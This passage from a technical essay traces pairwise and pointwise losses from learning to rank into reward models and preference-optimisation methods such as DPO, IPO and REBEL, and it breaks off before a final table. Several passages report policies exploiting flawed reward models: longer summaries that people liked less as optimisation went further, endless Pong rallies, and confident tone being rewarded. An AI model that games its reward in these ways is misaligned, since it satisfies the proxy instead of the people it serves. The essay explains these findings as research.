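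Airola, citing Chapelle and Chang, reports that most of the top systems used pointwise regression on the grades. He relays two possible explanations. The regression systems could learn nonlinear functions, unlike most ranking methods of the time, and some of the improvements earlier papers reported for ranking losses may have been due to chance.

The winner of the main track, however, did train for ranking. *Learning to Rank using an Ensemble of Lambda-Gradient Models* describes the winning system, which combined many models. Lambda-gradient methods push the scores of two documents apart by an amount that depends on how much swapping the documents would change the quality of the list. The contest measured quality by *expected reciprocal rank*, which assumes that a user reads down the list until a document satisfies them, so mistakes near the top count most. A method could do well on this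 measure without having the lowest disagreement error. The teams also used different models and combined them in different ways, so their placings can't isolate the effect of the loss. Still, the results show that pointwise regression could compete with the best ranking methods on real search data.

A flexible nonlinear function can avoid some of the problems of pointwise training. In the two-query example, a decision tree can give each range of x its own value, so it fits all four scores exactly and orders both queries correctly. It still has to predict well for new queries, but it no longer has to get the order within a query wrong to fit the levels of different queries.

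There is also a theoretical case for pointwise losses when items fall into two classes. Let A be the average of exp(−f(i)) over the relevant documents and B the average of exp(f(j)) over the irrelevant ones. The average exponential loss on pairs is A × B, which is never below the disagreement error. A pointwise method can minimise A + B instead. Because

A × B ≤ ((A + B)/2)²,

a small pointwise loss guarantees a small disagreement error. If A = 0.5 and B = 0.2, for example, the right-hand side is about 0.12, so at most 12% of the pairs can be in the wrong order.

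With a free intercept c and no complexity penalty, minimising the pointwise loss over f and c also minimises the pairwise loss. Adding c to every score divides A by exp(c) and multiplies B by exp(c), which leaves their product unchanged. The best c makes the two averages equal, and their sum is then 2√(A × B), which is smallest when the product is smallest. A similar result holds for squared loss on a single group.

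In *Bipartite Ranking through Minimization of Univariate Loss*, Kotłowski, Dembczyński and Hüllermeier (2011) proved that, for suitably weighted exponential and logistic losses, the disagreement error approaches its lowest possible value as the pointwise loss approaches the lowest value any function can achieve. Reducing the share of wrongly classified items does not guarantee this. The result is less helpful when the function's form is too restricted to get close to the lowest pointwise loss. For example, the linear function that best predicts the values may not order the items best.

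### When to train on pairs

For a single ranking with given scores, regression with a free intercept is a sensible first choice, and the Turku developers often found even plain regression competitive. When relevant items are rare, the intercept matters more, and choosing λ by disagreement error rather than squared error also helps.

There is more reason to train on pairs when the data contain many groups whose average scores differ for reasons that don't affect the order within a group. The parse results are the clearest example. These differences matter more when the function is more restricted, because a linear function can't learn a separate level for each group unless its features supply one. Subtracting each group's average from its scores is a simple alternative worth testing first.

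If people supply only comparisons, a program could train on single items by labelling every winner 1 and every loser 0, but each label would depend on the item's opponent. A good summary that loses to an excellent one would get a 0, while a poor summary that beats a terrible one would get a 1. Training on the score gap between the two items in each pair avoids this problem because it never compares the good summary with the poor one.

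## 2017–2022: reward models trained on human comparisons

A search engine uses its scoring function to sort pages that already exist. A reward model's scores serve as the goal for training a second system, called the *policy*, which produces the items itself, such as a robot's movements or answers to questions. In *reinforcement learning*, the policy produces many outputs, receives a number called the *reward* for each one, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those with high rewards. The reward model supplies that number.

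Training a policy on the scores makes errors in them more harmful. If a scoring function overrates some strange kind of page, the error affects a search engine only when such a page turns up among the results, but a policy trained on the same scores will tend to produce that kind of page.

### Clips of robots and video games

People can often recognise good behaviour without being able to write a formula for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. Earlier researchers had learned rewards from comparisons on small problems, mostly with hand-made features. Christiano and colleagues used neural networks on simulated robots and Atari games.

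While the policy acts and learns from the predicted rewards, a person compares pairs of one- to two-second video clips of its behaviour, and the program updates the reward model to fit the answers. The person can choose either clip, call them equally good or click "can't tell". The program discards the "can't tell" answers and, like RankNet, gives ties a target probability of ½.

People judge whole clips, but training the policy requires a reward at every step. Christiano and colleagues define a clip's score as the sum of its steps' rewards and put the two clips' scores into the Bradley–Terry formula. If the first clip's rewards add up to 3 and the second's to 2, the score gap is 1 and the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is 0.73. Minimising the logistic loss on these gaps trains a function that scores individual steps.

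They changed the formula in one respect. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person almost never picks the worse clip when the gap is large, but real people sometimes press the wrong key. Christiano and colleagues assume that 10% of answers are random, so the probability becomes

0.05 + 0.9 × (Bradley–Terry probability).

The adjusted probability of the person's choice never falls below 0.05, so no comparison can add more than 3.0 to the loss. If someone prefers a clip that scores 5 less than the other, the ordinary logistic loss has a slope of −0.99, while the adjusted loss has a slope of only −0.11. A mistaken answer therefore has little influence when the model correctly scores the other clip much higher. But the model also learns slowly from a correct answer when its scores are far apart in the wrong order.

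Human time was scarce, so Christiano and colleagues tried to choose useful pairs of clips for people to compare. They trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and used the average of their normalised outputs as the reward. To select new pairs, the program drew ten times as many as it needed and kept those on which the three models' predictions varied most. Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

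| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most, but often below training on the true reward |
| Backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
| Driving level with other cars | about 1,300 | Mostly succeeded, but changes of background confused the policy |

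The robotics tasks and Atari games already had reward formulas. Christiano and colleagues hid these from the policy and used them only to measure its success. The contractors typically took three to five seconds per comparison. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36, not much more than the $25 of computing for one Atari game.

These results show that the method can work with little human effort, but they don't show how reliably it works. Each robotics task had only one run with human answers, and one of the researchers supplied the answers for two of the eight tasks. In the game Qbert, the policy trained on human answers never got past the first level. In the racing game Enduro, training on human answers worked better than training on the game's own score. A policy exploring at random rarely passes a car and so rarely earns points, but people rewarded any progress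 towards passing one.

Christiano and colleagues also compared pairwise with pointwise training. A program that knew the true rewards supplied either the better clip of each pair or the exact total reward of each clip, which the reward model fitted by squared error. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, even though they hold less information, but neither method was consistently better on the Atari games. This is probably because rewards varied widely in size in the robotics tasks, which makes regression harder, while the Atari rewards had been limited to between −1 and 1. The result supports using comparisons when rewards vary widely in size, but Christiano and colleagues did not report whether rescaling the robotics totals would have made pointwise training work as well.

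### From clips to text

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the items were pieces of text. Labelers picked the best of four responses to a prompt, so that they could read the prompt once for every four responses. The reward model was a language model with one extra layer that outputs the score.

Stiennon and colleagues used the same design for Reddit summaries. They first trained a language model to imitate the summaries people had written. Copies of this model became the starting point for both the reward model and the policy. The policy then learned to maximise

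r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes summary y for post x, π₀ is the same probability for the original model, and β sets the strength of the second term, the *KL penalty*. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the original model to write a certain summary, it loses 2.3β. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model trained, and it also discourages the policy from writing the same thing every time.

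People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the Reddit authors' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy did better still, and people preferred its summaries about 65% of the time even after a correction for their greater length.

OpenAI then extended the method from summaries to many kinds of requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting models, called InstructGPT. Most of the prompts came from customers, and about 40 contractors judged the responses. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even for a policy with 175 billion, because training a larger one was sometimes unstable.

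To collect comparisons faster, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The pairs from one ranking are not independent. Six yes-or-no choices have 64 possible combinations, but only 24 of them correspond to a ranking of four responses.

Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled the pairs from all the prompts together, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. With nine responses to a prompt, each response appears in eight pairs, so it contributed to up to eight separate updates. The researchers solved the problem by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example and averaging the loss over them. Accuracy on new comparisons improved considerably.

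This also saves computation. The network scores each of the nine responses once, and the program computes all 36 gaps from those nine scores. It can add up the adjustments to each response's score before working backwards through the network, much as RankBoost added up the weights of an item's wins and losses. Averaging over the pairs also gives every prompt the same weight, whether it has four responses or nine.

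### Accuracy and agreement

To test the reward model on unfamiliar judges, Ouyang and colleagues divided the labelers into five groups and trained on four groups at a time. The model correctly predicted 72.4% of the preferences of labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of those in the group left out. The labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model only on Reddit posts and tested it on summaries of news articles. It agreed with the labelers 66.5% of the time, also close to the 66.9% rate at which they agreed with one another.

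The agreement rate alone doesn't show that these models were as good as the data allow, because two noisy labelers agree with each other less often than each sides with the majority. Assuming that labelers choose independently and differ only by chance, a model that always chose the majority's favourite would be right about 84% of the time if all pairs were equally hard, but only 72.6% of the time if labelers were unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest. The highest possible accuracy lies somewhere in that range.

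Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

The accuracy figures above are from 2020 and 2022 and are for models that are small by today's standards, but the training method has changed less than the models have. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls the Bradley–Terry loss the most common objective for reward models, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats it as standard.

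*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) built its reward model from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model with 72 billion parameters, by adding a linear layer that outputs one number. Training used the logistic loss on human preference pairs, in batches of 256 pairs. A single pass through the data gave the best results, which is consistent with the overfitting that Ouyang and colleagues had seen.

The source of the comparisons has changed more than the loss has. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes preference data as a noisy mixture in which another language model often judges the pairs. To handle the noise, it gives more weight to the more useful training examples and keeps the same loss.

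Some researchers think the design is too limited. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained only on which response won tends to learn surface features. If the better responses in the data are often more detailed or more polite, the model may reward detail and politeness even where they are irrelevant. A single number also cannot include reasoning about why one response is better. A model that predicted ratings could learn the same shortcuts, though, so the first problem is not specific to pairwise losses.

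### The same problem as web search

Stiennon and colleagues say that their approach to reward modelling comes from learning to rank. The parts correspond closely:

| Web search | Language models |
|---|---|
| Query | Prompt |
| Document | Response |
| Documents found for one query | Responses to one prompt |
| Relevance grades or clicks | Labelers' choices |
| RankNet's score for a document | Reward for a response |
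| Sort by score | Train the policy to raise the score |

The loss for a prompt x with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ is

log(1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)))).

This is RankNet's loss with a target probability of 1. In the rows before the last, the main difference is that RankNet took a list of features for each document, whereas a reward model takes the prompt and the response as text.

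### A free constant for every prompt

For a reward model, the responses to each prompt form a group, and adding a constant to all scores in a group leaves the gaps between them unchanged. *Poolwise* (2026) points out that replacing r(x, y) with r(x, y) + c(x), where c(x) depends only on the prompt, therefore changes neither the loss nor the pair accuracy.

Christiano's clips have a simpler version of this freedom, with only one free constant, because all clips from one task belong to a single group. Adding c to the reward at every step adds 25c to the score of every 25-step clip, which doesn't change the differences between scores. Christiano and colleagues removed the free constant by giving the rewards an average of zero. They also made all episodes the same length, because the moment when an episode ends can reveal what the task is. If episode lengths had varied, the constant would have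 mattered, since adding 1 to every step's reward adds more to the total for a long episode than for a short one. A robot whose episode ends when it falls could then gain by falling later.

For language models, developers usually set the average reward after training. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the rewards so that responses written by the labelers averaged zero. In the 2019 work on text, the researchers also divided the rewards by their standard deviation to give them a variance of 1. Both methods subtract a single constant from every reward, so any differences between prompts remain.

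*Helping or Herding?* (2023) shows that those differences cause trouble when a developer trains several reward models and uses the lowest of their scores, so that the policy gains only if all the scores are high. Suppose model A gives two responses scores of 3 and 2, and model B gives them 0 and 1. The lowest scores are 0 and 1, both from B, so the second response ranks higher. But the comparisons do not determine B's constant for this prompt, which could have been 10 higher. B's scores would then be 10 and 11, the lowest scores would be 3 and 2, both from A, and the first response would rank higher.

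The solution in *Helping or Herding?* is to add a small penalty to the loss for each pair,

η(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))².

If the gap between two scores is 1, the penalty is smallest when they are 0.5 and −0.5. With one pair per prompt, a flexible enough model can make every pair average zero without changing any gap, but with several responses per prompt it usually can't. For example, scores of 1, 0 and −1 average zero, but two of their three pairs do not. The penalty therefore also shrinks the gaps a little, which is a reason to keep η small.

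Adding a constant c(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x does not change the optimal policy. For each prompt, the policy is trained to maximize its average reward minus a KL penalty. Its response probabilities sum to 1, so the constant raises the average reward by exactly c(x) for every policy. The KL penalty does not depend on the rewards, so every policy's objective rises by the same amount and the same policy remains optimal. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) states this as a lemma.

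The formula for the ideal policy makes the cancellation visible. The probability of each response is proportional to

π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

Suppose the original model writes two responses equally often, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The ideal policy writes the first with probability 0.88. Adding 100 to both rewards multiplies both terms by exp(200), which cancels when the program rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

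The scale of the rewards does affect the policy. Doubling them in this example raises the probability to 0.98, as halving β would. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation therefore changes how far the policy moves from the original model, unless the developer adjusts β to match. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, train robot policies for many users, each with a separate reward model, and standardise every reward model so that the same β suits all of them.

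*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) explains that the level of the rewards can still affect how well training works. A simple form of reinforcement learning samples a response and changes the policy by the reward times the gradient of the response's log-probability. Suppose two responses are equally likely, their rewards are 1 and 0, and the policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of the first response. The gradients are 0.5 and −0.5, so the update is either 0.5 or 0, with an average of 0.25. If both rewards are 100 higher, the updates are 50.5 and −50. The average is still 0.25, but estimating it would take a huge number of samples. Subtracting the average reward, which is 0.5 in the first case and 100.5 in the second, makes both updates exactly 0.25.

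### Small gaps and least squares

The logistic loss is closely related to the squared loss of RankRLS. Write d for the score gap between the preferred and the rejected response. For small d, the logistic loss is approximately the first three terms of its Taylor series:

log(1 + exp(−d)) ≈ log 2 − d/2 + d²/8.

Since (d − 2)²/8 = d²/8 − d/2 + ½, this becomes

log(1 + exp(−d)) ≈ (d − 2)²/8 + log 2 − ½.

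The constant log 2 − ½, about 0.19, does not affect training, so while the gaps are small, minimising the logistic loss is much like fitting every gap to 2 by least squares. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of expansion to compare losses for training language models.

RankRLS fits every gap to 1, but the choice between 1 and 2 only changes the scale. If f = 2g, then

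Σ (d − 2)²/8 + λ‖f‖²

is half of what RankRLS minimises for g with a penalty weight of 8λ. So if the complexity penalty is strong enough to keep all gaps small, a kernel method with the logistic loss gives nearly the same order as RankRLS.

A reward model has no such guarantee, because the gaps between its scores grow during training. The approximation applies at first if the new output layer gives all responses similar scores. Each comparison then pushes its two scores apart with about the same force, so the total push on a response's score depends on its wins minus its losses.

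The table shows where the two losses part. The squared loss includes the constant 0.19.

| Gap | Logistic loss | Squared loss | Logistic slope | Squared slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4.02 | 4.69 | −0.98 | −1.50 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 1.32 | −0.73 | −0.75 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.32 | −0.27 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.19 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.69 | −0.02 | 0.50 |

Between −1 and 1, the two losses are almost identical. At a gap of 2, the squared loss stops pushing the scores apart, while the logistic loss still pushes slightly. At a gap of 4, the squared loss pulls the scores together as hard as it pushed them apart at 0, even though the order is right. When a pair is badly misordered, the squared loss pushes harder than the logistic loss, so a mislabelled comparison can do more damage.

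Disagreement among judges keeps the losses closer together. If a share p of the judges prefers one response, the logistic loss is lowest at a gap of log(p/(1 − p)), and the squared loss at 2(2p − 1):

| Share of judges | Best gap, logistic | Best gap, squared |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.60 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.96 |
| 100% | infinite | 2 |

The choice of loss should matter little for close calls, which make up much of human preference data. It matters more for pairs on which everyone agrees, because the logistic loss never stops widening the gap between the two scores, as Tang and colleagues note. Most data sets contain only one judgement per pair, so each of those pairs counts as unanimous in training. In practice, the gaps stay finite because similar pairs have conflicting labels, a penalty limits the weights, or the developer stops training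 early.

### Beyond the compared responses

Much of the mathematics was decades old by 2017, but most of the earlier ranking experiments had been run under different conditions. Many of them derived their comparisons from given scores, so the comparisons could not contradict one another. People's comparisons do contradict one another, and not always by accident. Two reasonable labelers may want different things from an answer, or, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns, a labeler may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. Christiano's formula assumes that labelers choose at random 10% of the time, which accounts for slips but not for lasting differences of taste or mistakes that many labelers share.

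The comparisons also cover only a tiny part of the texts the reward model may have to score. A search engine chooses from a list of existing pages, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces can write more than 10²⁰⁰ different texts of 47 pieces, which was about the maximum length of Stiennon's summaries. Nearly all of these texts are gibberish, but people have compared only a minute fraction of the sensible ones, so the reward model has to generalise from about 65,000 comparisons.

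Stiennon and colleagues had labelers improve summaries with small edits. The larger reward model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, compared with 84.1% for a separate group of people. The model also rejected 97.2% of summaries in which someone had swapped the roles of the people involved. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, the model preferred the new version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

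In a ranking program, a bias toward length would put some long summaries a little too high. A policy can raise its reward by writing longer summaries, and Stiennon's policies did write longer ones, although some of the extra length was probably useful. As training goes on, the policy's text looks less and less like the text people compared, so the reward model's accuracy on the old comparisons becomes a weaker guide to its accuracy on the new text. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised far enough, people liked the summaries less even though the reward model predicted they would like them more.

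Christiano and colleagues had already seen this in the game Pong. When they collected all comparisons at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal. Some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and so played endless rallies. They fixed this by collecting new comparisons as the policy changed. Stiennon and colleagues did this in large batches and also relied on the KL penalty. New comparisons cover the policy's current behavior, but people have to spend time making them. The penalty requires no extra comparisons, but it also discourages improvements that would take the policy far from the original model.

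## Since 2023: squared and pointwise losses in language-model training

A developer who uses a reward model has to train two systems, first the reward model and then the policy. *Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, trains only the policy and treats the policy itself as a scoring function. Rearranging the earlier formula for the ideal policy gives the reward as

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x),

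where π₀ is the starting model and Z(x) is the number by which the formula divides to make the probabilities add up to 1. Computing Z(x) is hopeless for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible text. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. DPO therefore scores a response by

f(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

and minimises the usual logistic loss on the score gaps. All scores are zero when training starts. If β is 0.1 and the policy has made the preferred response four times as likely as before and the rejected one half as likely, their scores are 0.14 and −0.07.

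Any other loss on score gaps can replace the logistic loss. Since 2023, researchers have returned to both of its older alternatives, the squared loss on score gaps and losses on single items.

### IPO: fitting the gap to a fixed number

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that DPO can make the KL penalty useless. If everyone prefers one response to another, the logistic loss is minimized by an infinite gap between their rewards. The optimal policy then never produces the rejected response, however large the penalty's weight β is.

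Few real preferences are unanimous, but small samples often make them look that way. If 80% of people prefer a response, three judges will all choose it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

Their remedy, *identity preference optimisation* or IPO, replaces the logistic loss with

(f(x, y⁺) − f(x, y⁻) − ½)².

This is the fixed-gap form of pairwise regression with a target of ½ instead of 1. Written in terms of the log-ratios log(π/π₀), without the factor β, the target gap is 1/(2β), so a stronger penalty means a smaller target. For two responses that start out equally likely, one of which always wins, the methods end with these probabilities for the winner:

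| β | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.99 |

The squared loss penalizes gaps that are too wide. This is a defect for ranking but an advantage in IPO, where a wide gap means that the policy has moved far from the starting model.

The ½ comes from the goal Azar and colleagues chose, which is to maximise the average probability that the policy's response beats one drawn from a fixed source, minus the KL penalty. They show that it is enough to fit each log-ratio gap to 1/β when the first response wins and to 0 when it loses. Each comparison enters twice, once in each order, so the fit settles halfway between these targets, at 1/(2β).

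A response's reward is then its average probability of winning, which depends on its opponents. A response that beats weak opponents 90% of the time and strong ones 30% of the time has a reward of 0.78 if four-fifths of its opponents are weak, but 0.42 if one-fifth are. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO to study this dependence because the choice of sampled responses and the choice of starting model are separate in the formula for the ideal policy.

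### Does the cure work?

Azar and colleagues tested IPO on toy problems with three or four possible responses and no prompts. In one, a beat b, b beat c and a beat c, once each. They trained each policy for 18,000 steps and repeated the test with ten random seeds. DPO always ended up choosing a, whatever the value of β, while IPO stayed close to the starting policy when β was large. The equations for least squares on pairs give IPO's exact scores, which are 1/3 for a, 0 for b and −1/3 for c. The policy therefore chooses a, b and c with probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 if β is 1, and 0.96, 0.03 and 0.001 if β is 0.1.

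They also report that DPO drives the probability of a response that never wins to zero. (The data set printed for this test compares only a with b, and then neither loss depends on c's score at all. The claim does hold if c loses a comparison.)

These tests show what each loss eventually produces if training continues long enough. Developers of language models usually stop much earlier, and Azar and colleagues accept that stopping early also limits overfitting. They suggest that the older two-stage method overfits less because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps the gaps between its scores finite. They left experiments on language models to future work, so their paper doesn't show that IPO produces better models.

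A policy that fits the gap perfectly can also remain more likely to write the rejected response than the preferred one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that this happens even at an IPO loss of zero if the starting model favoured the rejected response strongly enough. With β = 0.1, the target for the log-ratio gap is 5, so a rejected response that was e⁸ (about 3,000) times as likely as the preferred one before training is still e³ (about 20) times as likely afterwards. The KL penalty is partly meant to have this effect, but it means that a policy can score two responses in the correct order and still give the rejected one a higher probability.

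A more serious weakness is that the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-ratios. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that both DPO and IPO control the ratio between two responses' probabilities without keeping either probability near its original value. Suppose β is 0.5, so the target log-ratio gap is 1, and both responses start with a probability of 0.10. Probabilities of 0.05 and 0.018 would then meet the target almost exactly, even though the preferred response is half as likely as before. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be worse than both.

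The loss can have many solutions when the preference graph is disconnected, which is an old problem. Azar and colleagues write the policy's probabilities as proportional to exp(s(y)) and show that the quadratic part of the loss is a weighted sum of (s(y) − s(y′))² over pairs, which is a graph Laplacian form. If the data cover every response, the only change to s that leaves the loss the same is adding a constant to every s(y). This also leaves the policy unchanged, so the solution is unique. But if the data compare only two of three responses, the third can have any probability, and there are infinitely many solutions. Preference data for a language model omit almost all possible responses, so their probabilities are undetermined in the same way.

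### REBEL: fitting the gap to a difference in rewards

IPO aims for the same gap whether the preferred response is slightly better or far better. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, use the size of the difference. They start with a reward model, have the current policy π_t write two responses y and y′ to each prompt, and minimise

((1/η)(log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − log(π(y′|x)/π_t(y′|x))) − (r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))².

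The constant 1/η corresponds to β. After each round, the new policy replaces π_t and generates new responses. If η is 1 and the rewards are 2.0 and 1.5, the ratio of the better response's probability to the other's should grow by a factor of e⁰·⁵, or about 1.65. If the rewards are instead 5 and 1, the factor should be about 55.

The two language-model losses match the two forms of RankRLS:

| Method | Score | Target for the gap |
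|---|---|---|
| RankRLS on comparisons | f(x) | 1 |
| IPO | β log(π/π₀) | ½ |
| RankRLS on given scores | f(x) | s(i) − s(j) |
| REBEL | (1/η) log(π/π_t) | r(x, y) − r(x, y′) |

REBEL uses pairs even though every response has its own reward, because a pointwise regression would have to fit each reward to (1/η)(log(π/π_t) + log Z(x)), and Z(x) is unknown. Subtracting the expressions for two responses to the same prompt removes it. In the terms used for RankRLS, log Z(x)/η is a free intercept for each prompt, and training on pairs avoids estimating it.

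Gao and colleagues tested REBEL on the Reddit summaries from Stiennon's work. The language model GPT-4 compared 600 summaries from each policy with human-written ones. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary. PPO (*proximal policy optimisation*) is the standard reinforcement learning method for this task. Iterative DPO applies DPO's loss to pairs of fresh responses and labels the one with the higher reward as the winner.

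| Policy size | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 42.7 | 47.2 | 51.7 | 55.1 |
| 2.8 billion | 53.7 | 63.1 | 67.4 | 70.2 |
| 6.9 billion | 68.4 | – | 77.6 | 78.1 |

Ordinary DPO learned from a fixed set of human comparisons, so its lower scores may not be due to its loss. Iterative DPO is a fairer comparison because, like REBEL, it trains on the policy's own responses and uses the same reward model. REBEL scored 7 to 8 points higher than iterative DPO, a larger difference than the variation between training runs. With the largest policy, REBEL matched PPO, though PPO's score comes from another team's work. REBEL used less memory than PPO, which trains a second network to predict rewards.

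In a second test, the researchers used both methods to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same responses. For each prompt, they took the best and worst of five responses according to a reward model. DPO used only which response was better, while REBEL used the difference in reward. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which counts wins against a reference model, REBEL scored 48.3% and DPO 44.9% after a correction for length. Without the correction, REBEL scored 41.8% and DPO 41.6%. Their scores on the conversation tests MT-Bench and Arena Hard were almost equal. Two more rounds of REBEL raised its corrected AlpacaEval score to about 50% but lowered its Arena Hard score from 34.5 to 30.0.

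Gao and colleagues credit the extra information in the reward gap. That is plausible, but both comparisons with DPO change the loss as well as the information it uses. A logistic loss can also use the reward gap if the target probability is 1/(1 + exp(−gap)) instead of 1, as RankNet's loss allows. Only a test against that version could show whether squaring the error matters.

REBEL provably learns a policy that does nearly as well as any other policy if the regression error ε is small and the sampled responses cover what the other policy would write. After T rounds, the shortfall is at most proportional to √(1/T) + √(Cε), where C is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the other policy to its probability under the sampling source. If C is 1,000 and ε is 0.01, the second term is above 3, so the guarantee is weak for comparisons with policies that write very different texts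 from those sampled.

REBEL doesn't replace the pairwise reward model, either. It needs rewards as input, and in the summarization experiment they came from a reward model the same size as the policy. An error in the rewards becomes part of the regression target, so a policy that fits the target perfectly reproduces the error.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

Before 2024, public data sets contained either ratings or comparisons, each designed for one method, so they did not allow a fair comparison of pointwise and pairwise reward models. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at Nvidia, added comparisons to the HelpSteer2 data, which already had human ratings from 0 to 4 for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. People compared responses from that data and said how strong each preference was. The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct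 with each method and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better.

The best regression model scored about 93% and was trained only on the helpfulness ratings. The best Bradley–Terry model scored about the same, using a loss that gave strong preferences more weight. A model that combined the two approaches scored 94.1% and ranked first among more than 140 reward models in October 2024.

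This is consistent with the older experiments. A network with 70 billion parameters can learn a different level for each kind of prompt, so fitting the levels takes up little of its capacity. Fixed definitions for the ratings also keep those levels from being arbitrary. The near-tie doesn't show that ratings and comparisons are always interchangeable, because the annotators made the two sets of judgements separately and all these models scored so near the top of the test that a real difference could be hard to see.

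*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model with two output layers, or *heads*, on both comparisons and ratings. One head gives a single score and learns from comparisons with the logistic loss. The other learns to predict several ratings, such as correctness and verbosity, with squared error. Training minimises the sum of the two losses. Sculley's combined loss of 2010 had a similar purpose but trained a single score, while these two heads share only the features they use.

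To explain why the ratings should help the ranking, Zhang and colleagues argue that a small pointwise error guarantees accurate preferences. Let P be the preference probability computed from the learned scores, P* the one computed from the true scores, and MSE the mean squared error of the learned scores. They claim that, on average,

|P − P*| ≤ ¼√(2 × MSE).

The factor of ¼ in the bound is correct, because the logistic curve never rises by more than ¼ per unit of score gap. But the factor of √2 can be too small when the errors in the two scores have opposite signs, because they then add up in the gap. Suppose the true scores of two responses are 1 and 0, and the learned scores are 0 and 1. The MSE is 1, so the bound is 0.35, but the true preference probability P* is 0.73 and the learned probability P is 0.27, a difference of 0.46. Replacing √2 with 2 makes the bound valid for any errors.

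Even the corrected bound does not limit how many pairs are in the wrong order, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as a limit on misordering. If the true scores are 3.0 and 2.9 and the learned ones are 2.9 and 3.0, the MSE is only 0.01, but the order is wrong. A data set of such pairs would have a disagreement error of 1.

A small pointwise error does limit how often pairs with a large true gap are misordered. If a pair has a true gap of at least g and is misordered, the learned gap must be off by at least g. The average squared error of a gap is at most 4 × MSE, so the share of all comparisons that have a true gap of at least g and are misordered is at most 4 × MSE/g². With an MSE of 0.25, this bound is 25% for gaps of 2 or more and about 6% for gaps of 4 or more.

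The argument also applies poorly to the comparison head, because adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the preferences between its responses. A low MSE is therefore sufficient for accurate preferences but far from necessary, and a pairwise loss isn't designed to minimize it.

According to a second theorem, training both heads reduces the random error in the features they share, because each task adds information about them. This assumes that one set of features is right for both tasks. If the ratings need features that don't help with the comparisons, a small network may have to give up some accuracy on one or both tasks, and the theorem doesn't account for this.

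### What joint training achieved

The experimental results are stronger than the theory. With Mistral-7B-Instruct as the base model and 40,000 comparisons, adding the human ratings from HelpSteer2 raised the comparison head's RewardBench score from 68.5 to 77.8. The rating head gained more from the comparisons, rising from 66.0 to 79.9. With ten times as many comparisons and a larger set of ratings made by GPT models, the gains were smaller: the comparison head rose from 76.3 to 79.8 and the rating head from 76.3 to 80.7.

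In each case, the joint model had more data than the model it beat. Zhang and colleagues say that their 7-billion-parameter model outperforms a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same ratings, by 89.0 to 88.8, but the smaller model was also trained on 40,000 comparisons.

One of their smaller experiments comes closer to using equal data. They took UltraFeedback, a set of responses rated by GPT models, and turned the ratings into comparisons. All the models below started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the figures are RewardBench scores.

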